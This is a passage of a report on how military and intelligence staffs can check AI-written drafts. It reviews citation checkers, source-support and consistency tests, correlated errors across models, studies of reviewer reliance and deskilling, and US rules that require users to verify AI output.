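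The agency might reply in minutes if it has someone on duty, or in days if it doesn't. Asking also reveals what the brigade is interested in. If the agency refuses access, ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009) sets out how to settle the disagreement, but the major is unlikely to get a ruling by 0300. The person who answers also needs the right access, because a duty officer outside the compartment could search, find nothing and tell the major in good faith that no such report exists.

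The U.S. Senate bill would require labels on AI output used to develop intelligence that could inform lethal targeting. Each label would name the system, its task and a contact for questions about data inputs, system access or performance. That contact might be able to find out which records the model had retrieved, but might not be allowed to tell the major what they contained.

With five hours left, the major should probably run the automatic lookup on every citation and ask a cleared officer about the river crossing, because that line could lead the commander to move troops. The major can also send a drone to the riverbank to test the claim without anyone opening the intercept. Tanks moving toward the water would support the claim, though an empty bank at midnight would not disprove a crossing at 0300. Until an answer comes, the summary can include the line with the note "source not seen",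 so the commander knows nobody in the brigade has read the report behind it.

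## Do automated consistency checks help reviewers?

A consistency check automatically compares a model's statement with its sources, with the model's other answers or with a different model's answer. Most of these checks take seconds, so a staff could run them on every statement in a draft, including those nobody has time to check by hand, but each kind misses certain errors. In experiments, people generally judged answers better when software showed them relevant evidence, but they accepted more false answers when it showed them a machine-written explanation instead.

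### Looking up the citation

The simplest test checks whether a cited document exists. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) describes one for academic references. A program looks up the reference's title or identification number in an index and flags the reference if nothing matches. If it finds a record, it compares the authors, year and publication with those in the draft.

That comparison is necessary because a fabricated reference can be partly real. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) lists references that mix details from several papers, and others that use a real identification number from an unrelated paper. Its program scores the title, authors and journal separately for similarity, since requiring an exact match would be too strict. A military version could look up "Intelligence Report 0417" and compare its date, issuing agency and subject with those in the model's output.

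In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five such programs on 104 references from three academic documents. People had checked all the references and found problems with 33, ranging from wrong authors to works that nobody could find.

| Program | Bad references flagged | Good references flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | about 1.9 |
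| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | about 1.6 |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | about 1.4 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | about 0.7 |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | about 0 |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference, but it flagged half of the good ones. HalRef's flags were no better than chance on this test, though it was built for one style of paper. Garbled text from PDF files and gaps in the databases were common causes of problems. A headquarters with standard report numbers and a complete index should get far fewer false alarms, but a program that can't search restricted records will flag some real reports as missing.

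A lookup also can't show whether the report says what the draft claims. Report 0417 may exist and describe a different bridge.

### Comparing the sentence with its source

To check whether a draft's sources support it, a program splits the draft into sentences and pairs each one with the passage it cites. A language model then estimates the probability that the passage supports the sentence. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a sentence passes if that probability is at least 0.5.

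Some systems give the reviewer more than a pass or a flag. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) uses four labels: supported, overstated, on the same topic but without the claimed evidence, and irrelevant. If an intercepted message reads "be ready to cross" and the draft summary reads "will cross", the right label is "overstated", so the major approving the summary can see what kind of problem to look for.

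The results depend heavily on which program does the checking. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested five programs on 208 scientific claims that people had already compared with their sources. AttrScore, a small model that runs on local hardware, flagged 54% of the unsupported claims and 10% of the supported ones. GPT-4o, a much larger model, flagged 92% of the unsupported claims and 54% of the supported ones.

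Suppose a summary has 100 statements, five of them unsupported. At those rates, AttrScore would flag about 12 statements, including two or three of the unsupported ones, and checking them against their sources would take about 37 minutes. GPT-4o would flag about 56, including four or five of the unsupported ones, and checking them would take nearly three hours. Checking all 100 would take five hours, so GPT-4o would save a modest amount of time.

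When Goo and colleagues ran all five programs on the same model-written answers, the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. They compared three of the programs more closely and found that when one flagged a citation, another also did so less than a third of the time. A vendor's claim that only 3% of its product's citations are unsupported therefore means little unless the vendor names the checker.

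Much of the difference came from strictness. Once the researchers set three of the programs to catch the same share of unsupported claims, they performed about equally well. A headquarters could choose the setting itself with a method that Goo and colleagues describe. Staff collect n statements that they know are unsupported, run the checker on them and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − α of such statements, they set the threshold at the score in position k, where

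k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 examples and a target of 90%, k is 90. The checker then flags every new statement that scores no higher than the 90th example, and each new unsupported statement has at least a 90% chance of being flagged. This holds only if the new errors resemble the 99 examples. If they are harder to spot, the chance will be lower. The method puts no limit on how many true statements the checker flags.

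Even a perfect support test compares the draft only with the source it cites. If the source is wrong, as the outdated targeting data in Minab reportedly was, a faithful summary of it passes. A sentence can also pass because it matches last week's report on a tank battalion when it should have cited today's. The test also can't detect a warning that the model left out, because it checks only the sentences in the draft.

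### Asking the same model again

A program can run some tests without a source. If a draft puts the tank battalion on the east bank of the river, for example, the program can ask the model ten times where the battalion is and check whether the answers agree. It groups answers by meaning, treating two as the same if each implies the other, so "it has crossed" and "it is on the east bank" count as one answer.

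A common measure of the disagreement is semantic entropy:

SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

In the simplest version, pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers put the battalion on the east bank, the entropy is zero. If five say east, three say west and two say that no report gives a location, the entropy is about 1.03. The program flags answers with high entropy, on the theory that a model's made-up answers will differ from one another.

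*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) tests semantic entropy, a measure of disagreement among a model's answers to the same question, on four small open models. With the false alarm rate fixed at 10%, semantic entropy detected 51% to 57% of the questions likely to produce hallucinations in one set of questions and 76% to 87% in another. The models are old, and the test probably favored the method because a question counted as safe only if at least 18 of 20 answers matched the reference. A question with ten right and ten wrong answers therefore counted as a hallucination, and such questions are the easiest for a measure of disagreement to detect.

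Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't expose a mistake that it makes every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed data from 53 people in a graduate course who each asked models science questions 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

These were very hard multiple-choice questions, and a few of the official answers may be wrong. Some of the agreement also came from the model's tendency to favor certain answer letters. GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, but a smaller test of the newer Claude Opus 4.7, with ten answers to each of 48 questions, found that 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. A model summarizing a report it has been given should be wrong much less often, but it may misread an ambiguous line the same way ten times.

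### Second opinions on GenAI.mil

A different model might not share the first one's tendencies. GenAI.mil offers Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, which Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, describes as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". A second opinion is less useful the more often the models make the same mistake.

Language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped, even between models from different companies. A service that offers several of the leading models may therefore miss shared errors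 when it compares their answers.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that failed picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini alone was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but majority voting was a poor way to identify it.

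The overlap in errors varies a lot between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) looked at four pairs on hard science questions, counting only cases where at least one of the two models was wrong. One pair gave the same wrong answer in about 2% of those cases, and another did so in 47%. A staff therefore can't assume that Grok is a good check on Gemini until somebody has tested that pair. In most of these tests the models also answered without documents to consult, so their errors may overlap either more or less when they summarize the same reports.

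Suppose two models each get 5 of 100 four-option questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on a wrong answer about once in 1,200 questions. But if two of the five questions each model misses are the same, and the models pick the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, they would agree on a wrong answer about once in 83 questions, or about 14 times as often.

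A second model would still expose nearly four of the first model's five errors if the user opens the source whenever the two models disagree. A vote among three models would lose some of this benefit, because two models that share an error would outvote the one that is right. A statement that could move troops needs a source check even when the models agree.

How the user asks the second model probably matters too. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake. It also tended to overrate less accurate models, especially those from its own company. An officer could give the second model the original reports and the question, but leave out the first model's answer. This would keep the first answer from influencing the second, but it wouldn't remove errors that both models make on their own or a false statement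 in the reports. GenAI.mil runs on an unclassified network, so nobody can use it for a second opinion on a secret report.

### What people do with the evidence

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested whether search results help readers. They gave 560 people nine model-written answers each, divided equally between true answers, minor fabrications and major ones. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw three Google results beside each answer, and a third had to run a search themselves.

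On a five-point accuracy scale, people who saw no search results rated true answers 0.32 points higher than minor fabrications. The gap was 0.62 points for people shown search results and 0.74 for people who searched. For major fabrications, the gaps were 0.97, 1.34 and 1.53 points, in the same order. Ratings of true answers stayed level or rose, so the search results did not just make people more suspicious of all answers.

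The minor fabrications still received an average rating of about 3.4, on the believable side of the scale, and the researchers measured only ratings, not detection rates. About 91% of the searches also turned up a correct answer, whereas an analyst who searches for an enemy battalion will often find nothing.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national research agency, studied a task closer to checking a staff summary. Their 162 participants reviewed details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three passages picked by a search program, and the rest saw an AI-written explanation.

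In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious AI that was wrong half the time. The AI's answers came with links to sources, an explanation, both or neither.

| Study | What people saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
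| Irons and colleagues | Full article | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Irons and colleagues | Three passages | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| Irons and colleagues | AI explanation | 40% | 2% | 25 seconds |
| Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | Answer only | 22% | 33% | 58 seconds |
| Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | Sources | 32% | 27% | 79 seconds |
| Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | Explanation | 17% | 22% | 64 seconds |
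| Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | Sources and explanation | 23% | 20% | 82 seconds |

(The rejection rates for the Irons experiment are calculated from its published accuracy and acceptance figures, so they are approximate. Its times cover only the answers that people judged correctly.)

The passages saved more than a quarter of the time, and people caught no fewer errors, though they rejected more right answers. The AI explanations saved even more time, but people caught only 40% of the errors, compared with 74% with the full article. Overall accuracy differed much less, at 81% with the explanations and 86% with the article, because people with explanations also rejected fewer right answers. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.8, compared with 2.0 for the article group, so the explanations mostly made people more willing to accept answers.

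Irons and colleagues gave their AI checker the unusual instruction to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that it would indicate whether each answer was correct. A checker instructed to look for faults might do much better. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people react when a checker wrongly endorses an error than of how often that would happen.

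The results also depended on the type of answer. For simple details, such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries that drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text did better than people with explanations and somewhat better than people with passages, though the latter difference could be due to chance. A summary of forty reports is closer to this second type of answer.

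The rejection rates in the Theta experiment are low because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. People who click may already be more careful, so opening the source may not explain the whole difference.

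Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People rejected 30% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 17% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident on particular questions, so something else about those questions may explain the difference. Still, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues reasonably suggest that software should find and highlight contradictions. In an operations order, it could flag an attack time given as 0400 in the main text and 0500 in an annex.

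Highlighting has a mixed record in other experiments. It helped the clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues find many more omissions. But when Villavicencio and colleagues highlighted words with high model uncertainty, people were no more accurate. *HoT* (2025) reports that 63 students checked answers to arithmetic and reading questions faster when highlights marked the supporting facts. It also cites earlier work by Ramírez and colleagues in which good highlights saved time and poor ones made people less accurate.

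### How a checker can make review worse

When software highlights a few sentences, a reader may assume that it has checked the rest and found them sound. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a highlighting tool, warns against this assumption. It adds that tests comparing several answers from the model are least likely to flag a false claim that appears in all of them.

Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 40% of fabrications. A checker flags some of the fabrications, and the reviewer catches all of those. Whether the reviewer catches the others then depends on how carefully they read the unflagged text.

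| | Fabrications the checker flags | Share of the rest that the reviewer catches | Fabrications that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | – | 60% | 40% |
| Good checker, alert reviewer | 70% | 60% | 12% |
| Good checker, relaxed reviewer | 70% | 20% | 24% |
| Weak checker, relaxed reviewer | 30% | 20% | 56% |

The good checker helps even when the reviewer relaxes, although twice as many fabrications get through as with an alert reviewer. The weak checker leaves the staff worse off than having no checker. If the reviewer catches only 20% of unflagged fabrications, a checker must flag half of all fabrications to do as well as no checker. At its normal setting, AttrScore flagged 54% of the unsupported claims in its test, just above that threshold.

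Nobody has measured the 20% figure in a headquarters, and it may be too pessimistic. However, there is some evidence that people check less when they have such aids. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people opened links much less often when each step of the reasoning had a confidence score.

Other assumptions in the table also favor the checker. A reviewer who has seen dozens of false alarms may start dismissing flags. If the relaxed reviewer wrongly dismisses a fifth of the good checker's correct flags, 38% of fabrications pass, which removes nearly all of the benefit. The fabrications that software misses may also be the hardest for people to catch, such as an invented phase line with a plausible name. Even an alert reviewer would then catch fewer than 60% of them.

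A staff could reduce the risk by having the reviewer read the important lines before turning the flags on, though this takes time. It could also set the software to show the relevant source passage beside every statement without judging whether the statement is correct. The reviewer would then have no unflagged text to trust. In the Irons experiment, people who worked from passages caught at least as many errors as people who had the whole article.

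## Do staff who learn through AI drafts become weaker reviewers?

Seeing the right source passage beside a statement helps only a reviewer who understands the subject. Officers have usually gained much of that understanding by doing staff work themselves, and those who use a language model from the start of their careers may do less of that work.

Suppose a lieutenant on a battalion staff reviews a model's draft plan for moving 200 vehicles 40 kilometers by road at 20 kilometers an hour. According to the draft, the battalion will be in its new position two hours after it sets out. The lieutenant divides distance by speed, gets two hours and approves the plan. But with 100 meters from one vehicle to the next, the column is 20 kilometers long and takes an hour to pass any point, so the last vehicle arrives after three hours. A lieutenant who had planned a march by hand would have had to allow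 for the column's length and would look for it in the draft, but one who has only read finished plans may not know to check for it.

An experienced major could lose such knowledge after months of working from drafts, or a lieutenant could fail to gain it at all. The major may recover it quickly, but the lieutenant would have to learn it for the first time. It would also take longer to notice that lieutenants weren't learning, because they need about ten years to become majors.

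Officers can safely lose some skills. If reliable software calculates march times, they can forget the arithmetic, but they still need to know that the calculation must include column length.

### Experienced doctors after AI arrived

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. The clinics then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after.

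The share of unaided examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The software may not have caused the whole drop. The study had no comparison group of clinics without it. The clinics' workload also rose at the same time, from 795 to 1,382 examinations, as Poland suspended its screening program and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The patients differed somewhat too, although the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex.

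Doctors using the software found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, below the earlier unaided rate. The software normally raises detection, so the patients or the workload may have changed too, although doctors whose skill had declined might also find fewer adenomas with the software's help. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against blaming AI alone.

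A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI software, then with it, then without it. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

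| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was reliably better or worse at the end than at the beginning. But the results don't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, they are compatible with a fall to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

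Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. The decline may therefore last only while people are used to having help. If so, the Polish doctors could still recognize an adenoma but were probably searching less carefully.

This software is more like an automated consistency check than a drafting tool, because it marks suspicious spots for a person to examine. The closest military case is an officer who gets used to a checker's flags and then has to review a draft on a network without it. The search in *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in the Polish study. The paper calls that result an early signal, which seems about right.

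### Giving up sooner

People can also do worse soon after using AI because they try less hard. In the largest of three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 people worked through 11 fraction problems. About half could use GPT-5, which already had the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

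People who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone throughout. The two groups had scored about the same on an initial test. An earlier version of the experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its rules for excluding participants probably left more weak students in the AI group.

The AI users wouldn't have forgotten fractions in 15 minutes, but they had missed some practice, and some may have lost patience. Those who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, while those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%. People chose how to use the AI, so these gaps may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. The test also had no penalty for wrong answers, and an officer whose unit depends on the result would probably try harder.

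### Learning with the answer at hand

The evidence that beginners learn less with AI is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned who gets to use it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could ask GPT-4o for help, and it could see their work and write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

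The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the part of the quiz closest to reviewing a draft. The AI group was also not reliably faster.

The programmers without AI seem to have learned from their own mistakes. The typical member of that group ran into three errors and had to work out how to fix them, while the typical AI user ran into one. A lieutenant may learn about column length the same way, by planning a march and watching the last vehicles arrive an hour late.

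Programmers with seven or more years of experience also scored lower with AI, because the library was new to them too. A major who moves to an unfamiliar theater may be in a similar position, with long planning experience but little knowledge of the local roads and the enemy.

The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would last for months. The participants were told to work as fast as possible, and their jobs didn't depend on learning Trio. On the other hand, GPT-4o is an old model that only responds to prompts, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from newer tools that do the whole task on their own.

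A longer experiment in schools had a similar result. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports on nearly a thousand high school students who practiced mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot got 48% better grades on the practice problems. When they later worked without it, their grades were 17% lower than those of students who never had it.

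*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to spotting false statements than solving equations is. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed each item with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

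People were an average of 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot's help. But when they judged new items alone right afterward, they were 15 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. The fitted trends imply that their detection rate for fake items fell by about 26 points while their false alarm rate rose by only about 3, so they had become worse at telling real from fake, not just more willing to believe what they saw.

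The decline may not be a lasting loss of skill. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone used the chatbot, fell by only about 7 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. The study had no group that did the same task without a chatbot, so boredom or fatigue may explain part of the decline. As with the Polish doctors, the clearest weakness appeared while people were still using AI regularly.

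### Designs that did no harm

Bastani and colleagues also tested a tutor-like chatbot that gave hints without revealing the answer. Its users got 127% better grades on the practice problems, and most of the later harm disappeared. But KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that they did no better on the final test than students who had practiced alone.

Other researchers have found learning gains from AI help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, scores rose by 17% among those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT and by about 2% among those who got no help. The comparison favors AI, since students without it usually have a teacher or a textbook. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that an AI mentor that was not allowed to supply answers also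 helped disadvantaged students manage their own learning.

How people use an ordinary chatbot may matter just as much. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they worked. The twelve who had mostly relied on the AI to write or fix their code averaged about 33% on the quiz. The other twelve, who had asked about concepts or requested explanations, averaged about 69%, as high as the group without AI.

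Two of those twelve had let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. Two people are too few to show much, and more curious programmers may have chosen the better methods. But this approach would suit a staff, because the lieutenant could still start from a draft. Asking why the march takes two hours, and which vehicle arrives then, might reveal the missing hour.

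### What armed forces know about their own users

Some officers share the worry. French Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's transformation command, said in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* that people need "to be able to critique what we see from AI". The March 2026 article reports little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep users sharp or monitoring how AI affected them. A former senior military official who had worked on AI for combat thought the rush to deploy the models might be the reason.

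Defense One reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, worried about a different kind of dependence, in which users rely too much on a single untrustworthy tool. Adding more models to GenAI.mil addresses that risk, but it doesn't help a lieutenant who can't plan a march without a model.

The Pentagon's figure of 1.7 million GenAI.mil users can't settle the question either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that usage data show how people apply the skills they already have, but show little about whether they are gaining new ones. The paper also argues that the experiments are too small to show that AI is eroding learning on a large scale, and it doesn't claim that this is happening.

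None of the studies in this section tested whether officers could still find errors after long use of a model. The earlier experiments with cadets and officers were too short to show how a year of working with AI drafts affects a reviewer.

Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, writes in Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) that users need "a keen understanding of the subject material" to deal with hallucinations. He suggests optional courses on language models, perhaps with promotion points for junior enlisted troops. Such courses could teach people how models fail, but not the subject knowledge they need to check a draft, such as how long a column takes to cross a bridge. Wrong advice still misled some of the doctors in Pakistan after they took such a course.

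A staff college has more time than a headquarters, so it is probably the best place to build that knowledge. It could require students to write their first few plans of each kind without a model, and later let them use one and grade them on the errors they find. That order fits the experiments, though none of them tested it. Banning models entirely would leave graduates with no practice in reviewing a model's draft, which is now part of the job, while allowing them for everything could let students pass without learning to plan.

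### Keeping reviewers in practice

The simplest remedy is to do some of the work without AI. Suppose planning a march by hand takes an hour, and reviewing a model's plan takes 15 minutes. If the lieutenant plans every fourth march by hand, the extra time averages about 11 minutes per march. That time is easy to spare in garrison, but hard to justify in a brigade that has eight hours for everything.

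The experiments give good support for hand planning by a lieutenant who is still learning, especially if someone compares the planned arrival times with the real ones afterward. The case is weaker for experienced officers. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without the software after it was introduced, and their unaided detection still fell. If the cause was reduced effort, occasional unaided work may not be enough to restore it.

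Officers can also write their own version before they consult the model. In the experiments on time pressure, people who answered first accepted bad advice less often, so this can improve the current document. It may do less to preserve skill. Rani and colleagues had people judge every item before the chatbot responded, and their unaided accuracy still declined. But those people only chose "real" or "fake" and rated their confidence. An officer who works out a full march plan first gets much more practice but loses most of the time the model would have saved.

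A headquarters could also set its training tools to ask questions before giving answers. In the news experiment, people whose chatbot asked more guiding questions tended to do slightly worse during the conversation and better on their own afterward. The researchers looked at many such patterns, so this one may be due to chance. If the pattern is real, a questioning tool is suitable for training but not for urgent work in a command post.

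Periodic tests without AI would show whether any of this works. Asking officers to judge their own skills is a poor substitute. In the news experiment, about a quarter of participants grew more confident over the month that the AI had taught them something, while the group's unaided results got worse. The programmers judged their learning more accurately, because those who used AI reported learning less than those who did not, and they had in fact learned less.

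Someone would have to supervise the tests. When Shen and Tamkin first tried their experiment online, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next trial, after explicit warnings, about 25% of participants still did. An officer may also do well at the start of a shift and badly after several hours of AI drafts, so testing at both times would help separate lost skill from reduced effort.

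A test score also means little without something to compare it with. It is too late to measure how well most of GenAI.mil's current users reviewed documents before they had access to it. But a military service could randomly assign half of its new lieutenants to plan by hand for their first six months, let the rest work from AI drafts, and then have both groups review the same draft with planted errors.

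## What do defense and intelligence rules ask of the reviewer?

US rules make people responsible for what they produce with a model, and several also tell them to check its output first, but the rules give little guidance on how. A lieutenant who has never planned a march by hand has the same duty to verify as a major who has planned fifty, and none of the rules described below sets aside time for checking.

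### What each rule specifies

The U.S. Army memo *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) states most bluntly that users "should distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". They should also label any document that a model wrote in whole or in part. Users are "not inherently responsible" for what the tool produces, but they are responsible for the products and decisions they make with its help. So if a model invents a phase line, the captain using the model is at fault only if the line is still in the order when it goes out.

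These duties fall on the tool's users. A major who approves the captain's order without opening the tool may not count as a user, but approving the order still makes the major responsible for it. The label may be the major's only sign that a model helped write the order.

In January 2026 the Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (MARADMIN 018/26) made all personnel responsible for "critically evaluating and verifying" output from GenAI.mil before official use. The user is accountable for any resulting product. The message sets no method but refers readers to separate Marine Corps guidance from 2025. Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a plain-language guide for Marines, is stricter, though it is not an order. It calls for independent verification of every fact, citation and figure, and advises Marines to keep documentation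 of official products they made with AI.

ODNI's Directive 505 makes intelligence agency personnel accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and they must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" the AI's findings when appropriate. Agencies must also audit their AI periodically and give users a way to report poor performance.

The most detailed checking procedure is in the Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Before a public affairs office uses generative AI to write for the public, it needs a plan for who will review the text. The instruction suggests checking that quotations and claims are correctly attributed, and that the sources are authoritative and haven't been superseded by newer information. It applies only to public affairs, so press releases have a more detailed checking procedure than operational orders.

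Two higher-level documents set the direction for these rules. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued its AI strategy in January. The White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) in June. Neither document explains how a user should check a model's statements.

| Rule | Who checks | What they check, and how | Record | Who answers for errors |
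|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Army memo, June 2024 | The tool's user | All outputs, no method | Label on the document | The user |
| ODNI Directive 505, January 2025 | Intelligence personnel | AI findings "when appropriate", no method | Notice to recipients, audits of the AI | Intelligence personnel |
| Department of Defense public affairs instruction, July 2025 | A reviewer set by the office's plan | Text for public release, with suggested tests | Entry in the file's metadata, often a public notice | Department personnel |
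| Marine Corps message, January 2026 | All personnel | Any GenAI.mil output, no method | – | The user |
| Department of War strategy, January 2026 | – | – | Measures of speed, usage and mission impact | Project leaders, for their projects |
| White House memorandum, June 2026 | – | Testing of AI systems before and during use | – | Commanders and agency heads, for civil liberties and privacy |

The last entry has a narrow scope. Under the memorandum, commanders "remain responsible and accountable", but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, surveillance, civil liberties and privacy. A false statement about an enemy battalion falls under a commander's ordinary responsibility.

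It is not clear that any of these rules covers every analyst. The Army memo applies to Army organizations and the Marine message to Marines. The analyst behind the report on the Chinese ship worked at Special Operations Command, a joint headquarters that draws on all the services. This fits CNN's finding that there was no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

Allies have published rules too, though the best-known texts are statements of principle. NATO's 2021 AI strategy and Britain's 2022 policy on AI in defence both call for clear human responsibility, but neither gives instructions to an officer checking a draft.

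### Which rules are in force?

The Army's 2024 memo stays in effect until the Army supersedes it, rescinds it or puts it into a regulation. A later memo from the same office, the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025), covers a different subject and doesn't mention the earlier one. It requires the owners of AI systems to capture prompts and outputs and to keep those that qualify as official records. The duty to "distrust and verify" therefore still seems to apply, although the Army reviews its guidance every year and may have changed it.

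The January Marine message replaced one from 2024. It was probably still in force in the summer of 2026, because the plain-language guide treats it as current and also cites a Marine message from that July.

The June 2026 memorandum "rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden-era directive whose revocation the three senators criticized, and its "associated guidance". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls the old directive outdated and a burden on the adoption of AI.

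Much of the replacement had not yet been written in June. A governance policy for AI in national security systems was due by September 3. Standard methods for testing AI and a training curriculum that covers the limitations of current models were due by October 3.

Directive 505 probably survived the change, because its authority comes from statutes and an older executive order. But it requires the intelligence agencies' risk framework to include the minimum practices set out in National Security Memorandum 25 and a companion document. Unless ODNI has amended the directive, agencies that follow it as written must still include practices from a memorandum that no longer applies.

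The directive also covers some uses of a tool but not others. It exempts AI that a department provides if nobody uses it for intelligence purposes and it isn't on an intelligence network. An analyst at a military intelligence agency who drafts a travel memo on GenAI.mil is therefore outside Directive 505. If the same analyst then uses GenAI.mil to summarize foreign news reports for an intelligence product, the directive probably applies.

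Commentators disagree about the June memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays "lip service" to rights. But Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes it as one of two directives that signal a more cautious approach after a permissive start.

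The text supports both readings, since it requires faster adoption and also "rigorous" testing. The difference may not matter much to a reviewer with a draft to approve. Suppose the new tests show that a model gets 98 of every 100 statements right. That helps in choosing a model, but a summary with 100 statements will still contain about two false ones, which the reviewer has to find.

### Nominal and effective review

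Review is nominal when a rule simply requires someone to sign for a document or accept responsibility for it. It is effective only if the signer could realistically have caught the errors, which requires enough time to check, access to the sources, enough knowledge to recognize a mistake, and the authority to reject the draft.

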